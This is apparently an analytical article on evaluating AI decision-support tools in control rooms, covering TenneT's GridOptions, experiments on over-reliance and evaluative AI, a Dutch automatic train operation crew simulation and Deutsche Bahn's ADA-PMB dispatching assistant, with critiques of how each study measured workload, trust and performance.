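The System Usability Scale is a questionnaire of ten statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five are positive, for instance that the system is easy to use, and five are negative, for instance that it is needlessly complex. The standard score is

SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (p − 1) + sum of (5 − n)]

where p is the rating of a positive statement and n the rating of a negative one. Each statement adds between 0 and 4 points, so the total runs from 0 to 100. A user who gives the best possible rating to nine statements and a neutral 3 to the tenth scores 2.5 × 38 = 95.

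The three operators' average of 91.7 means their answers fell, on average, a little over three rating points short of a perfect set. Among the positive statements, they gave their lowest marks, 3 or 4 out of 5, to the one about whether the tool was well integrated. The scale measures how users experience a system, so a tool that gave wrong advice through a clear and pleasant screen could score just as high.

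### What the scores support

The evaluation shows only that TenneT's senior operators can use GridOptions in calm conditions, mostly without help, and that the three who rated its usability found it easy to use. This is still useful to know, given the trouble that ACAT's bus numbers caused. The evaluation also tested all the current users in their own control room, so it avoids the usual doubt about whether students or online workers resemble operators.

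The scores are weak evidence of team performance. Task success meant finding the right tables and drawings, which an operator could do perfectly without making the grid any safer. The test also had no condition in which operators solved the same congestion without GridOptions, so it can't show whether the tool saved time, lowered line loading or improved operators' choices.

The workload score is a weak basis for comparison. Viebahn and colleagues offer their results as a baseline for future tools and later releases, but the score was 0.0, the lowest possible, so no later release can improve on it. It also comes from three people, two of them chosen for their skill, and none was dealing with an emergency at the time. The researchers acknowledge that a more stressful situation might produce different results.

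The trust score comes from a questionnaire that asked mainly about AI decision support in general and whether operators would accept it in daily work. The operators had little familiarity with AI tools, were neutral about relying on them and were positive about their potential. Their answers don't show whether their trust matched how often GridOptions is right.

The most important gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is that no situation in the test included a less than ideal solution from the AI. They also suggest studying how operators recover from mistakes, since the operators made few in this test. The test therefore leaves *d* unknown in the formula for team accuracy, where it stands for the rate at which operators catch and repair wrong advice.

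Such a test could include events like one described in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis that Koster (2025) wrote with TenneT. Koster observed eight control-room operators across two half-shifts. During one of them, the loading on part of the grid rose to 110% of its limit, although the forecast showed no congestion. At 120%, the operator tested two switching options, but neither was enough. He then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left that section unable to withstand another failure, and arranged for two producers to cut their output. The overload was caused by a plant that was producing 70 megawatts when its declared output was zero.

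Koster's account of the event doesn't mention GridOptions. The tool relies on the same forecasts, so it would presumably have shown no congestion either. Researchers could replay that day in a simulator, with and without GridOptions, and measure how long operators took to doubt the forecast and how long the grid stayed insecure.

### Do options reduce over-reliance?

Viebahn and colleagues describe GridOptions as a form of "evaluative AI", an approach the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023. They expect its range of options to reduce over-reliance. This is plausible, because people who see a recommendation first tend to look for reasons it might be right, whereas comparing options requires them to think about the problem. The evaluation did not test whether GridOptions reduces over-reliance.

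*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI. In an online experiment, 375 people in Germany each read 20 characteristics of four individuals, such as age and education, and estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. One group worked alone. The other groups saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence on request. The version with buttons represented evaluative AI.

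The experiment scored estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person earns above the median and 0.64 if not, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. People working alone averaged 0.200, those with only a recommendation 0.173, and those in the evaluative group 0.230. Chance could explain the differences (p = 0.154). The evaluative group took about ten seconds longer per estimate than people working alone, and only 63% of its members opened both sets of evidence every time. When asked how they had decided, they mentioned fewer of the individuals' characteristics (1.6 on average, against 3.1), which suggests that they relied on the tool for some of their reasoning.

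This result is more a warning than a refutation, because the participants were not experts and made only four estimates each. The analysis also did not separate out the cases in which the model was wrong, so it doesn't measure over-reliance directly. Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) with the opposite result. People who sorted houses into three price bands made better decisions with evidence than with recommendations, and took no longer.

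Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied how much evidence people require before they say yes. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI's answers, prepared in advance, were right 70% of the time. One group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation, one group with nothing else, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The "hypothesis-driven" group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

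The analysis separates skill from caution:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here H is the share of real themes that a person detects, F is the share of false themes that the person accepts, and Z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Skill is d′, and c is the threshold for saying yes. Someone with H = 0.80 and F = 0.20 has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Someone with H = 0.90 and F = 0.35 has almost the same d′, 1.67, but a lower threshold, c = −0.45, so they accept more themes, both real and false.

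Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold did. It was 0.19 lower for people given a recommendation alone than for people who had no AI, 0.34 lower for those also given an explanation, and 0.21 lower for those with tools for exploring alternatives. In the hypothesis-driven group it was 0.09 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. That group was the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the group given a recommendation alone.

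These results favour GridOptions' design over adding explanations to a single recommendation, but only slightly. The hypothesis-driven group's threshold differed from the recommendation-only group's by about 0.10, less than twice the standard error of either estimate. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but people without AI were very cautious (estimated c of 1.16), so recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on which error is worse. If the question is whether a switching plan is safe, lowering the threshold for saying yes is clearly more dangerous than raising it.

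### Pilots with a flawed list of options

The evidence closest to a control room comes from aviation. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator choose an alternative airport when they could not continue as planned. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tool in three emergencies. In the first, an engine failure, the tool gave good advice. In the second, a passenger's heart attack, the researchers expected pilots to disagree with the tool's choice of Casablanca, but nearly all of them chose that airport, including those without AI.

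In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool favoured nearby Hanover. Many other flights would also divert there, however, and the tool did not take traffic into account. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered nothing beyond what its table displayed. They then counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

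| Version of the tool | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table of airports, no AI | 1 of 8 |
| Up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints about each airport, no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Hints during normal flight, recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 |

Only the increase from 1 to 6 was statistically significant (p = 0.02, one-sided test). Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between recommendations (6) and hints (4), in the same direction, about 30% of the time.

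The version that pilots over-relied on most already showed several options. Düsseldorf, a workable choice, was third on its list, and only one of the eight pilots took it. Showing several options therefore did not prevent over-reliance when the tool ranked them. Hints could also mislead pilots. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. GridOptions also uses red and yellow cells, which might similarly lead an operator to pass over a sound strategy.

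The recommendations did not reliably save time either. In the engine failure, pilots decided faster with any of the three AI versions than with the plain table, but those with recommendations alone were no faster than those with hints. When Hamburg closed and there was little time pressure, decision times did not differ significantly.

The study was limited because it had only eight pilots per version, each working alone in a cockpit that normally has two. Only one scenario had a hidden flaw, and it always came last, after the tool had already given sound advice. The study is still stronger evidence about over-reliance than the GridOptions evaluation, because professionals faced advice that was wrong for a reason they could have spotted.

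The main difficulty with GridOptions is that all its strategies come from the same forecast and grid model. If the forecast leaves out a plant producing 70 megawatts, every strategy contains that error. Comparing the strategies helps an operator weigh trade-offs, such as less switching against lower loading, but it won't reveal a mistake they share. To catch one, the operator needs a reason to check information from outside the tool.

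### Designing GridOptions for teamwork

Information currently flows in one direction, from GridOptions to the operator. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a version in which operators can also steer the search. The work is part of AI4REALNET. The researchers listened to operators think aloud in two control-room sessions and concluded that teamwork should change with the time available:

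- In real time, the problem is clear but urgent. The operator limits the search to one region and a few minutes, and the tool returns options from which the operator picks one plan.
- Later in the same day, the forecast is less certain. The operator fixes the setting of one substation, asks for a new search around it, and repeats this to build a set of plans to apply in stages as congestion grows.
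- For the next day, forecasts may disagree. The operator asks for plans under different forecasts and has the tool test each plan against the other forecasts.

The researchers mapped each pattern with the Joint Control Framework, this time adding a second timeline for the AI's perceptions and actions. They designed a screen that shows expected congestion up to 48 hours ahead, with the operator's chosen strategies lined up beneath it.

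No operator has tested this design in the published work. Koster explains in the thesis that staff shortages made it impractical to involve operators, and that many of the envisioned functions did not yet exist. Instead, the lead engineer of the optimisation tool and a TenneT control-room researcher each reviewed mock-ups in a one-hour session. Both considered the design feasible and liked how it showed whether plans still worked as forecasts changed. The researcher found the panel for managing reports confusing. The engineer questioned how much control operators need, since a good optimiser should ideally do the job by itself once they have set its limits.

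A trial could help settle that disagreement. Steering lets operators use information the tool lacks, such as the presence of a maintenance crew at a substation. But an operator who fixes one substation's setting excludes every strategy that needs a different setting there. If the best strategy is among them, the tool will return the best of the rest without showing that a better one was excluded. Researchers could detect this by running an unrestricted search on the same problem and comparing its best strategy with the one the operator chose.

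## Railway crews in a simulator: the Dutch automatic train operation study

TenneT's operators tried GridOptions one at a time, but people in control rooms often hand work to each other. A Dutch railway study put whole crews into linked simulator rooms and compared today's operation with one in which trains drive themselves. Controllers reported a higher workload with the automatic trains, partly because some replanning had moved to a different role. The study doesn't show whether the trains ran better or worse, because technical faults prevented the researchers from analysing the crews' performance.

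*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which is part of the research programme of Europe's Rail, a partnership between the European Union and the rail industry. The study tested automatic train operation (ATO) at grade of automation 2, in which the train accelerates and brakes by itself while a driver stays in the cab to supervise and take over when necessary.

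The automation in this study is software on the train that calculates how to drive from the timetable and track data. It is not a learned AI model and does not recommend decisions to the control room, so the study can't show how crews respond to wrong advice. The study is still a useful example of how to test a crew, because it covered three roles that share one traffic plan. An AI dispatching tool could also shift work between those roles, and a test of one person at one desk would probably miss this.

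### Three linked rooms

The study took place in Utrecht at the simulation centre of ProRail, the company that manages the Dutch tracks. Two traffic controllers and a network controller worked in one room and a train driver in another, with the simulation leaders in a third room between them. The rooms were connected by telephone, as in real operations. The simulated lines ran from Hoofddorp to Weesp and included Schiphol Airport station.

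Dutch traffic controllers each set train routes in their own area, and each network controller replans, reroutes or cancels trains across several of these areas. *Agent-Based Analysis of Airline and Railway Command and Control Systems* (Lo and Bouarfa, 2021) distinguishes regional network controllers, who manage the traffic of one control centre, from national ones.

The researchers recruited enough people for eight crews, but extreme weather cancelled one day and two participants fell ill. That left seven simulation days and 26 professionals: 7 drivers from the passenger operator NS, 13 traffic controllers and 6 network controllers. A simulation expert who knew traffic control filled in for missing controllers. The participants had worked in rail for almost 14 years on average.

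Each crew completed four sessions in the same order:

| Session | Operation | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current | Several trains run 6, 7 or 10 minutes late and delay others |
| 2 | Current | After 10 quiet minutes, a police intervention holds a train at Schiphol and a switch fails at Diemen Zuid |
| 3 | Automatic | Same as session 1 |
| 4 | Automatic | Same as session 2 |

Every simulated train in sessions 3 and 4 was automatic. Before those sessions, the participants watched a demonstration, had lunch and received brief training on the new functions. They rated their workload on a 7-point scale after each session and answered questions about trust before the first session and after the last.

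### What the crews reported

The table shows mean workload, with the number of people who gave a rating in brackets.

| Role | Delay, current | Delay, automatic | Disruption, current | Disruption, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 (6) | 3.0 (3) | 3.0 (5) | 3.2 (6) |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 (13) | 3.6 (9) | 3.6 (9) | 4.0 (13) |
| Network controllers | 2.2 (5) | 3.3 (4) | 3.5 (4) | 4.0 (6) |
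| Everyone | 2.8 (24) | 3.4 (16) | 3.4 (18) | 3.8 (25) |

The bottom row includes the drivers, but the tests comparing current with automatic operation cover only the traffic and network controllers. Dressler and colleagues left the drivers out because their workload stayed fairly stable and earlier research had found that drivers of automatic trains tend to have too little to do. The controllers' average rose from about 2.6 to 3.5 in the delay scenario and from about 3.6 to 4.0 in the disruption. The increase was statistically significant for the delay scenario (p = 0.02) and for the two scenarios combined (p = 0.01), but not for the disruption alone.

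The researchers used a mixed model, which gives each participant their own baseline and estimates the average change from it. This lets them use ratings from people who missed a session. But only 13 of the 19 controllers rated the automatic delay session, and the estimate could be misleading if the six missing ratings would have differed from the rest, for example because those controllers' runs went badly.

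The model also accounts for differences between people but, as described, not between crews. Controllers in the same crew deal with the same trains, colleagues and software faults, so their ratings are likely to be correlated. The 19 controllers in seven crews therefore provide less information than 19 who worked separately, and the correct p-values are probably somewhat higher than those published.

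Even in the automatic disruption, the controllers' average rating was only 4.0, the middle of a scale from 1 to 7, so the increase also does not mean that they were overloaded. But one rating for a whole session can hide a few minutes in which a controller could not keep up, and those minutes matter most for safety.

Trust fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a scale of 1 to 5 (p = 0.045). Aoun, Sehic and colleagues (2026), in *Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment, including testing Operational Concept (OC)*, also give this result as a total over five statements, which fell from 17.5 to 15.9 out of 25. The average total fell by 2.7 points among network controllers, 1.7 among traffic controllers and 0.7 among drivers, but the differences between roles were not statistically significant.

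The evidence for a loss of trust is weak. The p-value is just below the usual limit of 0.05, and the study included several tests. Participants rated their trust at the start and end of the day, which included morning sessions without automatic trains, so they may have been reacting to a simulator that kept breaking down. Another rating after session 2 would have separated the morning's effect from the afternoon's.

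### How replanning moved to another desk

A Dutch traffic controller currently deals with a late passenger train locally by changing the time at which the system will set its route. The planned times stay the same, and passengers see them with the delay added. An automatic train, however, follows the times in the plan, so if it is six minutes late and nobody updates its plan, the software tries to meet times that are no longer possible. In the simulated system, the network controller had to resolve the delay by changing the train's path in the traffic management system (the software that holds the traffic plan), a task network controllers do not have today.

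Traffic controllers' workload also rose, even though they no longer had to adjust the route-setting times. Both groups said that the way the system handled information from the automatic trains required more actions. Handing over a task can also create work, because a traffic controller who used to deal with a delay alone may now have to explain it to a colleague, wait for the new plan and check that it fits the routes.

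The simulation may understate the network controller's workload in a real control room. Suppose each traffic controller's area has five late trains an hour that need a new plan. The network controller then has to replan a train every six minutes with two areas, as in the simulator, but every two minutes with six, while each traffic controller still has only five late trains an hour. A trial that tests shifting work towards one role should therefore give that role its full number of areas, if necessary with staff or software playing the other traffic controllers.

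Automatic driving also requires a more precise plan. Dutch traffic control plans in minutes, while drivers and the onboard software work in seconds. Aoun and colleagues describe a computer test on the same lines in which 38 trains followed a timetable that was supposed to be free of conflicts. The software found that two of the trains would need the same section of track at once, for up to 52 seconds. A conflict that short can easily go unnoticed in a plan made in whole minutes.

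Changing planned times can also hide delays. If the crew moves a train's planned arrival from 10:14 to 10:20 and it arrives at 10:20, it is on time by the new plan but six minutes late for its passengers. Researchers comparing current with automatic operation would have to measure both against the original timetable, or the automatic trains could look punctual just because someone had edited the plan.

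Dressler and colleagues see two ways to resolve the mismatch. ProRail could develop the traffic management system to fit the present Dutch roles, or redefine the roles to fit the system's European design. Each option would produce a different team, so crews would have to test whichever one ProRail chose. The traffic and network controllers did not consider the present version acceptable for operational use. Testing the trains' software alone would not have revealed this, because the software can follow a correct plan perfectly no matter how much work it takes to keep the plan correct.

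### Automatic runs always came second

Every crew worked with the automatic trains in the afternoon, in scenarios it had already handled in the morning. Participants agreed that knowing the scenarios made the automatic runs easier, with average agreement of 4.2 out of 5 among traffic controllers, 4.0 among drivers and 3.7 among network controllers. This practice should have lowered the workload ratings, but they rose, which makes it more believable that automatic operation demanded more of the controllers.

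Other effects of the order could have raised the ratings. By the afternoon, the participants had been working for hours in an unfamiliar simulator, using functions they had only just learned. They reported getting used to the new screens quickly (averages of 4.0 to 4.3 out of 5), but they didn't have years of experience with them. Practice and fatigue would affect the ratings in opposite directions, so the study can't establish how much of the increase of about 0.9 points in the delay scenario came from automatic operation.

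Because the scenarios were repeated, the crew knew in session 4 that a train would be held at Schiphol and a switch would fail at Diemen Zuid, so the session could not test how quickly people notice trouble. Researchers who wanted to keep the order could add a fifth session at the end of the day, repeating the delay scenario under current operation. The difference between sessions 1 and 5 would show the combined effect of practice and fatigue. It would be better to start half the crews with automatic operation, preferably with scenarios of equal difficulty but different trains and locations.

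All the drivers knew the line, but only 5 of the 13 traffic controllers and none of the network controllers knew the area. By the end of the day, the network controllers were still neutral about whether they had got used to it (3.3 out of 5). This affects the comparison because automatic operation gave extra replanning to the network controllers, who knew the area least. Network controllers who worked there every day might have found the new task much easier.

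### A traffic system without conflict detection

The crews had to keep a more exact plan without software to help them do so. The simulated traffic management system was "passive", meaning it neither detected conflicts between trains nor proposed solutions. The trackside part of the automation, which passes the plan on to the trains, was passive too. Only the onboard software was active, and it worked out how to drive each train and sent back a new estimated time of arrival.

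An active trackside system would include a generator of "train path envelopes", according to Europe's Rail's *FP1*, a collection of summaries from the project that built the simulator. An envelope lists points along a train's route, with a time window for passing each one. By adding a point before a busy section, the generator can slow a following train slightly so that it doesn't have to stop at a signal.

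Aoun and colleagues report a separate technical test of this generator in four scenarios. It resolved the 52-second overlap by adding one such point, without changing the traffic plan. In another scenario, a late train was blocking the next one's way into Schiphol. The generator reported this conflict but could not resolve it, so a signaller moved the second train from platform track 105 to 106. The software then confirmed that the conflict was gone, but the trains still reached Schiphol 322 and 197 seconds late.

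This test makes it plausible that an active system would relieve controllers of some of the work they complained about, but it did not measure workload, and Aoun and colleagues warn that frequent new advice from the generator could increase it. In the crew study, the researchers rated the technology at readiness level 5 and guessed that human readiness was only about level 3. The study measured one unfinished version of automatic operation, so it should not count as evidence against automatic trains in general.

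Testing the unfinished system with a crew was worthwhile because it showed the developers which missing function controllers needed most. It also revealed a weakness in the case for automatic trains. In computer simulations without operators, Aoun and colleagues found that automatic operation with a driver could cut running times on the Dutch lines by about two seconds per kilometre. Those simulations assumed smaller safety margins in the timetable, for example 15 seconds less between trains. When trains fall behind such a timetable, controllers have to replan them, and the crews had rejected the available way of doing this. Dressler and colleagues advise using the crew results in a business case only as an illustration until the system is more mature.

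### No record of how the trains ran

The researchers had planned to measure each person's performance, but technical problems sometimes forced them to pause or interrupt a run, so they did not analyse the system's logs. Aoun and colleagues include performance indicators in their description of the method, but the published results of the crew study include no figures for delays, cancellations or response times.

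The study measured the crews' experience but not their results, so the workload ratings don't show whether controllers who worked harder also kept the trains more punctual. If they did, ProRail would have to decide whether the gain was worth the effort. If delays grew longer despite the extra work, the argument against the design would be much stronger.

Some of the lost information may be recoverable from the researchers' telephone logs, which give the time, length and direction of calls, and from their video and audio recordings. They did not analyse this material for the published report. They could measure how long a crew took to reroute the first train after the switch failed, even if the run was interrupted later. They could also count the actions needed to replan one late train, to check the controllers' claim that automatic operation added steps.

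Even with complete logs, the researchers would have had to decide what counts as good performance. Lo and Bouarfa list the official Dutch indicators, which include passenger punctuality on the main lines, train punctuality on regional lines and customer satisfaction. They also cite an earlier study in which traffic controllers disagreed with their organisation, and with each other, about which indicators were best. Researchers should report cancellations separately from delays. If one crew cancels a train to protect the rest of the timetable and another keeps it running late, comparing them only on total delay will favour one crew's priorities.

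Observers saw no change in how drivers and traffic controllers worked together, though participants expected fewer calls in real service, where drivers now sometimes phone to ask about a delay or to suggest that they can make up time. Each run had only one real driver and the other trains were simulated, so the trial did not test what happens when several drivers want an explanation at the same time.

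Trials with real trains can supply some of the missing outcome data, although they rarely involve a full control-room crew. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes a trial in which drivers in Utrecht remotely drove a train about 120 kilometres away, mostly between Hengelo station and a yard in Enschede. They completed 92 runs on a busy eight-kilometre route. Dressler and colleagues note that remote-driving demonstrations in the Netherlands and Switzerland provided information on how long the work takes, which the crew simulation could not.

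### How realistic was the simulator?

Participants rated the simulator's validity, or how closely it matched their real work, at 3.5 out of 5 on average. The questionnaire has nine statements in three groups:

- Psychological reality concerns whether things such as the screens and workstations resemble the real ones.
- Structural validity concerns whether participants find the simulated system as a whole realistic.
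- Process validity concerns whether activities such as communication work as they do on the job.

Traffic controllers gave the simulator 3.9, network controllers 3.4 and drivers 3.1. The difference between traffic controllers and drivers was statistically significant (p = 0.03). A few drivers said that missing details, such as location signs beside the track, made their work harder. The drivers' ratings are less representative because all the drivers were test drivers who had taken part in earlier trials of automatic trains.

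The average of 3.5 applies only to the simulation of current operation. Participants filled in the questionnaire at session 2, before they had used the automatic version. They could not have compared that version with daily work anyway, because Dutch control rooms do not yet operate this way. The good score therefore gives limited assurance about the automatic version.

Perceived realism also doesn't show that the simulator's results predict what would happen on the railway. A stronger check would be to replay a real disruption in the simulator under current operation and compare the crews' delays and decisions with what happened that day. If they were similar, researchers would have more reason to trust the simulator's results for a system that does not exist yet.

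The scenarios were also mild. Technical limits ruled out a serious incident, and *TE12 Enabler 12*, the Europe's Rail description of the demonstration, specifies that the demonstration would not include a real-time interlocking. The crews therefore faced late trains, a police intervention and a faulty switch, but no emergency in which a wrong decision could endanger anyone.

### What earlier railway experiments measured

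British researchers had already measured performance as well as workload in a signalling simulator. In *Impact of automation* (2015), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three levels of automation. At the lowest level, signallers controlled every train's route themselves. At the middle level they sent trains along predefined paths, and at the highest they supervised automatic route setting, software that sets routes from the timetable. The researchers tested each level in normal and disrupted traffic and recorded the signallers' performance, workload and activity. Perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between signallers at the highest level.

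The Dutch controllers reported the opposite change in workload, probably because the two systems automate different jobs. Automatic route setting does work the signaller would otherwise do, whereas automatic train operation does the driver's work, and in the Dutch simulation controllers had to supply the exact plan the trains needed. A company considering whether automation will reduce its controllers' workload should therefore ask whose task the software takes over and who has to keep its data up to date.

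Situation awareness is also missing from the crew study's list of measures, although Aoun and colleagues name it among the aims of the tests. Methods for measuring it were available, since Julia Lo, who led the work on Dressler and colleagues' report at ProRail, had studied the subject for years. *Gaming Simulation and Human Factors in Complex Socio-Technical Systems* (Lo, 2020) presents a pilot and a main study of whether traffic controllers' situation awareness is explicit or implicit. Explicit awareness is what controllers can state when asked, as in the SAGAT freeze test, while implicit awareness shows in what they do. A test based only on questions would underrate an experienced controller who holds back the right train but can't name every train nearby.

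Lo also used social network analysis, which maps who communicates with whom, to study workload and situation awareness across the Dutch railway in a table-top simulation. The same method would suit the conversations recorded in the crew study, including calls. If automatic operation makes the network controller a bottleneck, the map should show more conversations with the network controller in session 3 than in session 1. The recordings could then show whether traffic controllers were passing on information the network controller needed or asking why a new plan had not arrived.

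## Measuring in live railway operation: Deutsche Bahn's dispatching assistant

The Dutch simulator study has no figures on how the trains ran, but a working railway routinely records every train's delay. DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, has been trialling its dispatching assistant ADA-PMB in control centres since 2020. Its published results compare trains that ran in the order the tool advised with trains that didn't. They don't show how the railway would have run without the tool.

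### How ADA-PMB calculates its advice

At the start of each run, the software records where the trains are, which routes the interlocking has already set and which tracks are unavailable. It usually plans the next 20 minutes, or longer on single-track lines where trains can pass each other only at widely spaced stations. It then works out each train's possible routes and speeds. The number of combinations grows quickly. In an example from Zieger and Richta, one train has ten speed profiles between two signals.

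The core of ADA-PMB is mathematical optimisation, not a learned model. A commercial solver has 60 seconds to find the routes, speeds and train order with the least total delay at customers' stops, taking account of the trains' priorities. To save time, the software gives the solver hints, which steer the search without restricting it. Some come from simple rules and some from the previous run's plan. If that plan has nothing usable for a train, a machine-learning model trained on earlier runs predicts the train's speed profile. Richta (2025), who heads the team behind the tool, reports in conference slides that these learned hints improve performance by up to about 10%. The team also tested learned hints about train order but found no significant gain.

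Richta (2025), in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, gives a legal reason for choosing optimisation. DB InfraGO must treat all train companies equally, including Deutsche Bahn's own. Because optimisation uses an explicit objective and constraints, DB InfraGO could show the regulator how the tool reaches its advice.

Trains keep moving while the solver is working, so the software checks the plan against their latest positions before it gives advice. It can then recommend a different train order, track or line.

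### A target for the optimiser alone

The solver also calculates a lower bound, a level of delay that it has proved no plan can beat. The distance between the plan and this bound is the gap:

Gap = (delay in the best plan found − lower bound) / delay in the best plan found

If the best plan found leaves 50 minutes of delay and the lower bound is 46, the gap is 4/50, or 8%. ADA-PMB turns a plan into advice only if the gap is no more than 10%. According to Zieger and Richta, a typical target is for at least 90% of runs in the peak period to meet this limit.

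This standalone measure helps developers decide how large an area a single copy of the software can handle. But a plan can be optimal only for the data in the snapshot. If a track closed five minutes ago and nobody entered the closure, a plan that uses the track can still have a gap of zero. The target also allows one peak-period run in ten to produce no advice, and those failures may well cluster in the minutes with the most conflicts, when dispatchers most need help.

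### From a recommendation to a moved train

Suppose train 1234 is on time and a faster train, 567, is three minutes late behind it. ADA-PMB recommends that 567 overtake at the next station. With the separate window that dispatchers have used in the pilots, the advice can fail at any of these steps:

| Step | How the advice can be lost |
|---|---|
| The software takes a snapshot | A closure or a train's position is missing or wrong |
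| The solver looks for a plan | It finds none within 10% of the bound in 60 seconds |
| The software checks the latest traffic | Train 1234 has already left the station |
| The dispatcher reads the separate window | The dispatcher is watching the main system or is on the telephone |
| The dispatcher finds both trains in the main system | There is no time to search for the train numbers |
| The dispatcher judges the advice | The dispatcher rejects it |
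| The dispatcher telephones the signal setter | The line is busy, or the time left runs out |
| The signal setter checks safety and sets the routes | The signal setter objects, or makes the change too late |
| The trains move | Train 567 loses more time on the way, and 1234 waits for nothing |

The signal setter's step can include copying timetable data by hand into the system that sets routes automatically, as Wühr, Schön and colleagues (2024) describe in *Autopilot für Stellwerke*.

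Small losses at each step add up. Suppose dispatchers read 90% of the advice, find the trains in time in 95% of those cases, agree with 90% of what they check and reach the signal setter in time in 95% of cases, and signal setters carry out 97% of requests. Only 71% of the advice would then reach the trains. Of the 29 recommendations lost in every 100, dispatchers would have rejected about 9 on their merits. A better algorithm would not recover the other 20. In the second part of the article, Richta likewise says the greatest difficulty is fitting such tools into existing systems and work, not the algorithm.

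DB InfraGO plans to put the advice into the main dispatching screens. A dispatcher would accept it with a click, and the signal setter would then receive it on screen and accept or reject it. The two would telephone only if they disagreed. According to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* (2025), the company aimed to have the display ready by December 2026 and the full digital process by the end of 2027.

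On parts of the line between Munich and Lindau, signal setters also do the dispatcher's job and receive the advice directly. This avoids a telephone call but leaves no second person who might notice a poor recommendation. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Autopilot for Interlockings* argues for fully automating the link between dispatching and signal setting, because future traffic management systems are expected to make decisions too frequently for staff to carry out by hand.

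### What a field trial could measure

Once dispatchers and signal setters accept advice on screen, the software can record the time of each step. A field trial could then measure:

- **Advice shown:** how many recommendations appeared, and how much time was left to act on each.
- **Advice read:** how many the dispatcher opened. A click doesn't prove that the dispatcher read the advice carefully.
- **Advice accepted:** how many the dispatcher and the signal setter each approved.
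- **Advice carried out:** how many trains then ran in the advised order or on the advised track.
- **Time to decide:** the time from display to acceptance or rejection, compared with the time available.
- **Delay afterwards:** the later delay of every train affected, including the one that had to wait and any that had left the area.
- **Overrides that proved right:** how often the dispatcher's own choice caused less delay than the advice would have.

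The last measure takes the most work to estimate. Researchers could replay the situation in a simulator, once with each choice, using the breakdowns and late departures that followed. They should not use ADA-PMB's optimiser to score its own advice from the same snapshot, because if the snapshot was missing a closure, the optimiser would score a sensible override as a mistake.

Records of overrides could also reveal unequal treatment of train companies. Even if the tool treats them equally, dispatchers could reject its advice more often when it would hold back a particular company's trains.

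The timing of overrides could also show how errors affect dispatchers' trust. Richta warns that people often expect too much of an AI tool at first and then lose all trust in it after one error. Researchers could test this by comparing each dispatcher's acceptance rate before and after an obvious mistake. The current window collects only anonymous thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so researchers can't use it to track changes in an individual dispatcher's behaviour.

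### What the Frankfurt figures compare

The main published results come from the Frankfurt–Hanau pilot and concern the order in which trains merge onto a line. Richta reports that staff followed the advice 7,183 times and did not follow it 3,048 times, a rate of about 70%. Following it improved trains' timing against the timetable by an average of 100 seconds. The effect varied widely and was largest at Hanau West. It was weak at Frankfurt's main station, so passengers travelling there may have gained much less than the average.

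Richta and Deutsch (2024) had already presented the 70% and the 100 seconds in March 2024, in *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn*. They state explicitly that the comparison is between trains dispatched in the recommended order and trains dispatched in a different order. ADA-PMB was running in both cases.

The 70% figure therefore measures how often dispatchers' decisions agreed with the advice, not how much they relied on it or how good it was. It includes every case in which they would have chosen the same order without the advice, and with two trains, choosing at random would match the advice half the time.

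The 100 seconds may partly reflect when dispatchers follow advice. They leave more of it unused under heavy load, when trains lose more time anyway. Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that the order of the trains makes no difference to delay, and that dispatchers follow 85% of the advice in calm hours but 50% in busy ones:

| | Calm hours | Busy hours | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
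| Advice followed | 5,100 | 2,000 | 7,100 |
| Advice not followed | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| Average delay when followed | 30 s | 275 s | 99 s |
| Average delay when not followed | 30 s | 275 s | 199 s |

This useless advice appears to save 100 seconds per train, and dispatchers follow 71% of it. The real advice is probably better than useless. Richta describes the 100 seconds as a statistical estimate, but the slides mention no adjustment for how busy the line was. Comparing similar conflicts at the same place and hour would remove much of this distortion, but not the effect of information that dispatchers had and the tool lacked, such as a driver's report of a fault.

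The Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026) has since cited the figure with more confidence than the comparison supports. In its report on making German railways more reliable, it states that DB InfraGO has already demonstrated an improvement of "up to" 100 seconds per train on pilot lines. It presents an average as a maximum and omits what the company compared.

### AI dispatching on the S-Bahn networks

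Deutsche Bahn has a second tool, KI Dispo, for the dispatchers who work for train companies. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in a simulated railway. It can show the effects of an action up to an hour ahead. Richta reports that the regional operator DB Regio uses it successfully in its Stuttgart and Munich control centres, but gives no figures.

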